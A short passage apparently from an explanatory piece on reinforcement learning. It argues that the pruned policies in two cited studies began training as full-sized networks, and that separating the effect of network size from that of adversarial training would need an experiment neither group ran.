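The pruned policies also spent the first quarter of their training as full-sized networks. A large network may help a policy find a good way of moving, even if a much smaller one can carry it out afterwards. To separate the two, researchers would have to train networks of several widths from scratch, with and without an adversary, until returns stop rising. Neither Lechner and colleagues nor Pedley and colleagues ran that experiment.
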